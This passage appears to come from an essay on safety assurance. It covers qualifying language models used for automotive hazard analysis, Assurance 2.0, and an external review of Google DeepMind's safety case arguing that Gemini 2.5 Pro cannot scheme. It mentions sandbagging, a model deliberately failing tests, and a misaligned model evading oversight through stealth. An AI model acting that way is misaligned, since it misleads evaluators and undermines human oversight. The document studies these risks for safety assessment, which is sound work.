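A higher number means engineers need more evidence about the tool. The qualification method also depends on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*.

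Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a team that packs its software into an archive with a Zip program. Zip could corrupt a file, so it can affect safety. But if the team unpacks the archive and compares the files with the originals, it will almost certainly notice any corruption, so Zip needs no qualification.

### A model that drafts a hazard analysis

Car engineers begin safety work with a hazard analysis. They describe what could go wrong in a driving situation, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the later safety requirements are. Some hazards need no ASIL.

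Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models on this task using 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all concerning unintended drive force. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events correctly was 0.20 out of 1. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models gave no safety level to 14.9 per cent of the hazards that needed one.

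Suppose a team asks a model to draft the hazard analysis for a new car. A rating that is too low could lead engineers to leave out a safety requirement, so the tool can affect safety. If 200 hazards need a safety level, a model with the average error rate will mark about 30 as needing none. If an engineer reading the draft catches 60 per cent of these errors, 12 will remain. If engineers rate the hazards without seeing the draft and catch 90 per cent, three will remain.

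The model may also leave out hazards, which reading the draft is unlikely to reveal. The tool confidence level should reflect whichever error is harder to detect:

| How the team uses the model | Confidence of catching a low rating | Confidence of catching a missing hazard | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do their own full analysis, then compare it with the draft | High | High | TCL1 |
| Engineers review the draft | Medium | Low | TCL3 |
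| The model reformats a finished analysis, and a program compares the two versions | High | High | TCL1 |

These ratings are judgements because the definitions of high and medium confidence give no percentages. The two arrangements that avoid qualification save the least work, since engineers still do the whole analysis.

The middle row may even be too lenient. The ISO scheme treats the engineer's review as a separate safeguard, but Siddique argues that an AI draft makes engineers worse at noticing what the draft leaves out. He therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including the order in which people and models work, instead of the model alone.

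### Where the scheme strains

A team that wants to rely on reviewing the draft has to qualify the model, for example by testing it extensively. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-verification tool, standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262 assume that a verification tool always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs because of random sampling, the way its provider groups requests, or an unannounced update. Passing a test once therefore does not show that the model will pass it again. Engineers can estimate an error rate by repeating the tests, but that rate may apply only to the exact set-up they tested.

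When Wu and colleagues told models to write out their reasoning first, the share of hazards wrongly given no safety level rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. In the example with 200 hazards, the draft would contain about 82 of these errors instead of 30. For hazards at level C, the highest in the collection, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. Yet at least six of the nine models chose the correct level more often overall, probably because many hazards needed none. A team that compared only overall accuracy could therefore have picked the more dangerous prompt.

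Under the FAA's guidance, developers must analyse the impact when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, and may have to verify the tool again. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) lists changing model versions as one concern about whether a certification remains valid. A team can keep using one version, but only while it has access to it.

The hardest problem is the lack of a specification. Under DO-330, the tool's user writes down what the tool must do, then tests it against those requirements in the setting where the team will use it. For Zip, the requirement is that the unpacked files match the originals. "Find every hazard" can't be tested this way because nobody has a complete list of hazards. Siddique adds that a hazard's correct rating depends on the setting. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm might be a minor hazard in a supervised factory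 and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia.

A narrower requirement may still be testable. Two engineers reviewed each case in the SAFARI collection and agreed about 90 per cent of the time before a senior engineer settled their differences. They were reviewing existing analyses, which may have made agreement easier, but the figure suggests that engineers can establish correct ratings for a single, well-understood malfunction. Passing such a test would qualify a model to rate that malfunction, but not to find new hazards.

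According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the European body EUROCAE aimed to finish ED-324, the first aviation standard dedicated to AI, in December 2026. Siddique says that the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 has an annex on qualifying AI tools but does not account for how AI output affects the engineers who read it.

### Autonomy, impact and observability

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) propose the IAO taxonomy for language models. It classifies each use of a model by its potential impact, the model's autonomy, and how observable the output is. Impact resembles the first question in the ISO scheme, and observability affects the chance that someone will detect an error. Autonomy is a useful addition because the same mistake is more dangerous when a model acts on its own result than when an engineer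 must approve it.

In the hazard-analysis example, impact is high, and autonomy is low if an engineer has to sign the analysis. Observability is harder to judge, because an engineer can see every rating in the draft but not the hazards it omits. A team that called the draft fully observable would underestimate the risk.

Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can substantially benefit engineers but pose significant risks without safeguards. They also warn against rejecting the tools without good reason. Their position is more permissive than that of NASA's Graydon and Lehman.

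### Assurance 2.0

Tool rules help a reviewer decide whether to rely on a particular result, but the reviewer must also judge whether the results add up to a case for safety. For this, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0*. They want each step to be deductive, so that its conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are. The people writing the case then have to state, and find evidence for, assumptions they might otherwise leave out, such as the deployment argument's assumption that the developer tested for every dangerous ability.

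The evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)].

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that hardly distinguishes the two, and negative for evidence against the claim.

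In the deployment argument, *c* is the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and *e* is a clean set of test results. If the tests never raise a false alarm and find a real ability with probability *d*, the measure equals *d* / (2 − *d*). The misleading summary in Step 2 implied that *d* was 0.86, which gives 0.75, while the full notes implied 0.19, which gives about 0.11. The same clean results go from strong to weak evidence once the reviewer knows how the testers obtained them. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby also attach little meaning to the absolute confidence figures that the Bloomfield and Rushby method produces for a whole argument.

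Authors must also search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, such as the objection that the exercises are unlike real networks. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the model deliberately failed. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. Minor doubts may remain if the authors have examined and consciously accepted them.

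This standard depends on how thoroughly people search for doubts, since authors cannot resolve an objection that nobody has raised. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a different team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case used Assurance 2.0. The company had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people. It then cited tests to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

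According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, worked out independently how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and stating its argument unusually clearly, but they found serious gaps.

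Some gaps concerned what the case was meant to establish. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident causing losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a small group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

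The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody needed to act covertly in either case. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they do not show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed, but the CrowdStrike failure shows that one change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight.

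The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the company's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. This is the gap in Step 2 of the deployment argument. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them look at it from different angles, but that the results themselves were "not directly useful".

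The three countercases attacked different parts of the argument:

- **Tests:** the company had not ruled out sandbagging, and its stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested.
- **Human oversight:** AI systems can work faster than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.
- **Development process:** testing the finished model is not enough without evidence about how the company built it and how the organisation manages risk.

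Under the recommendations, developers should describe the whole system, including its tools and users, and say what observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case. If they keep evidence confidential, they should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis. They should also look for signs that the people responsible understand the risks, since a company can have a safety case without anyone using it.

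The review is good evidence that outsiders with limited access can find important faults. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0, because Robin Bloomfield, who helped devise the method, co-wrote the paper.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who write a safety case must show that a system is safe, so they may overlook signs that it is not. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), this problem is central to Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases and to Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod crash. Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

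Leveson, a safety engineer, argued on a mailing list (subject line *NYTimes*) that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She thought fixed rules based on past experience would work better than asking certifiers to judge each argument separately. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

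Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but they reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout a system's life. They similarly criticize current AI safety cases, which developers often write after building the model, to justify releasing it.

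Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias. They write that outside reviewers help but usually arrive late, so safety-case authors should look for defeaters and counterevidence at every step. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case also followed Leveson's suggestion and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Her preferred alternative, fixed rules, is harder to apply to advanced AI because there is little past experience to base them on.

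Reviewers who set out to find fault can develop the opposite bias, as the model reviewers did when they were told that a sound physics solution had the wrong answer. A countercase is therefore most useful when other people can check its objections. For example, anyone can confirm what happened in the CrowdStrike outage, whatever the reviewers hoped to find.
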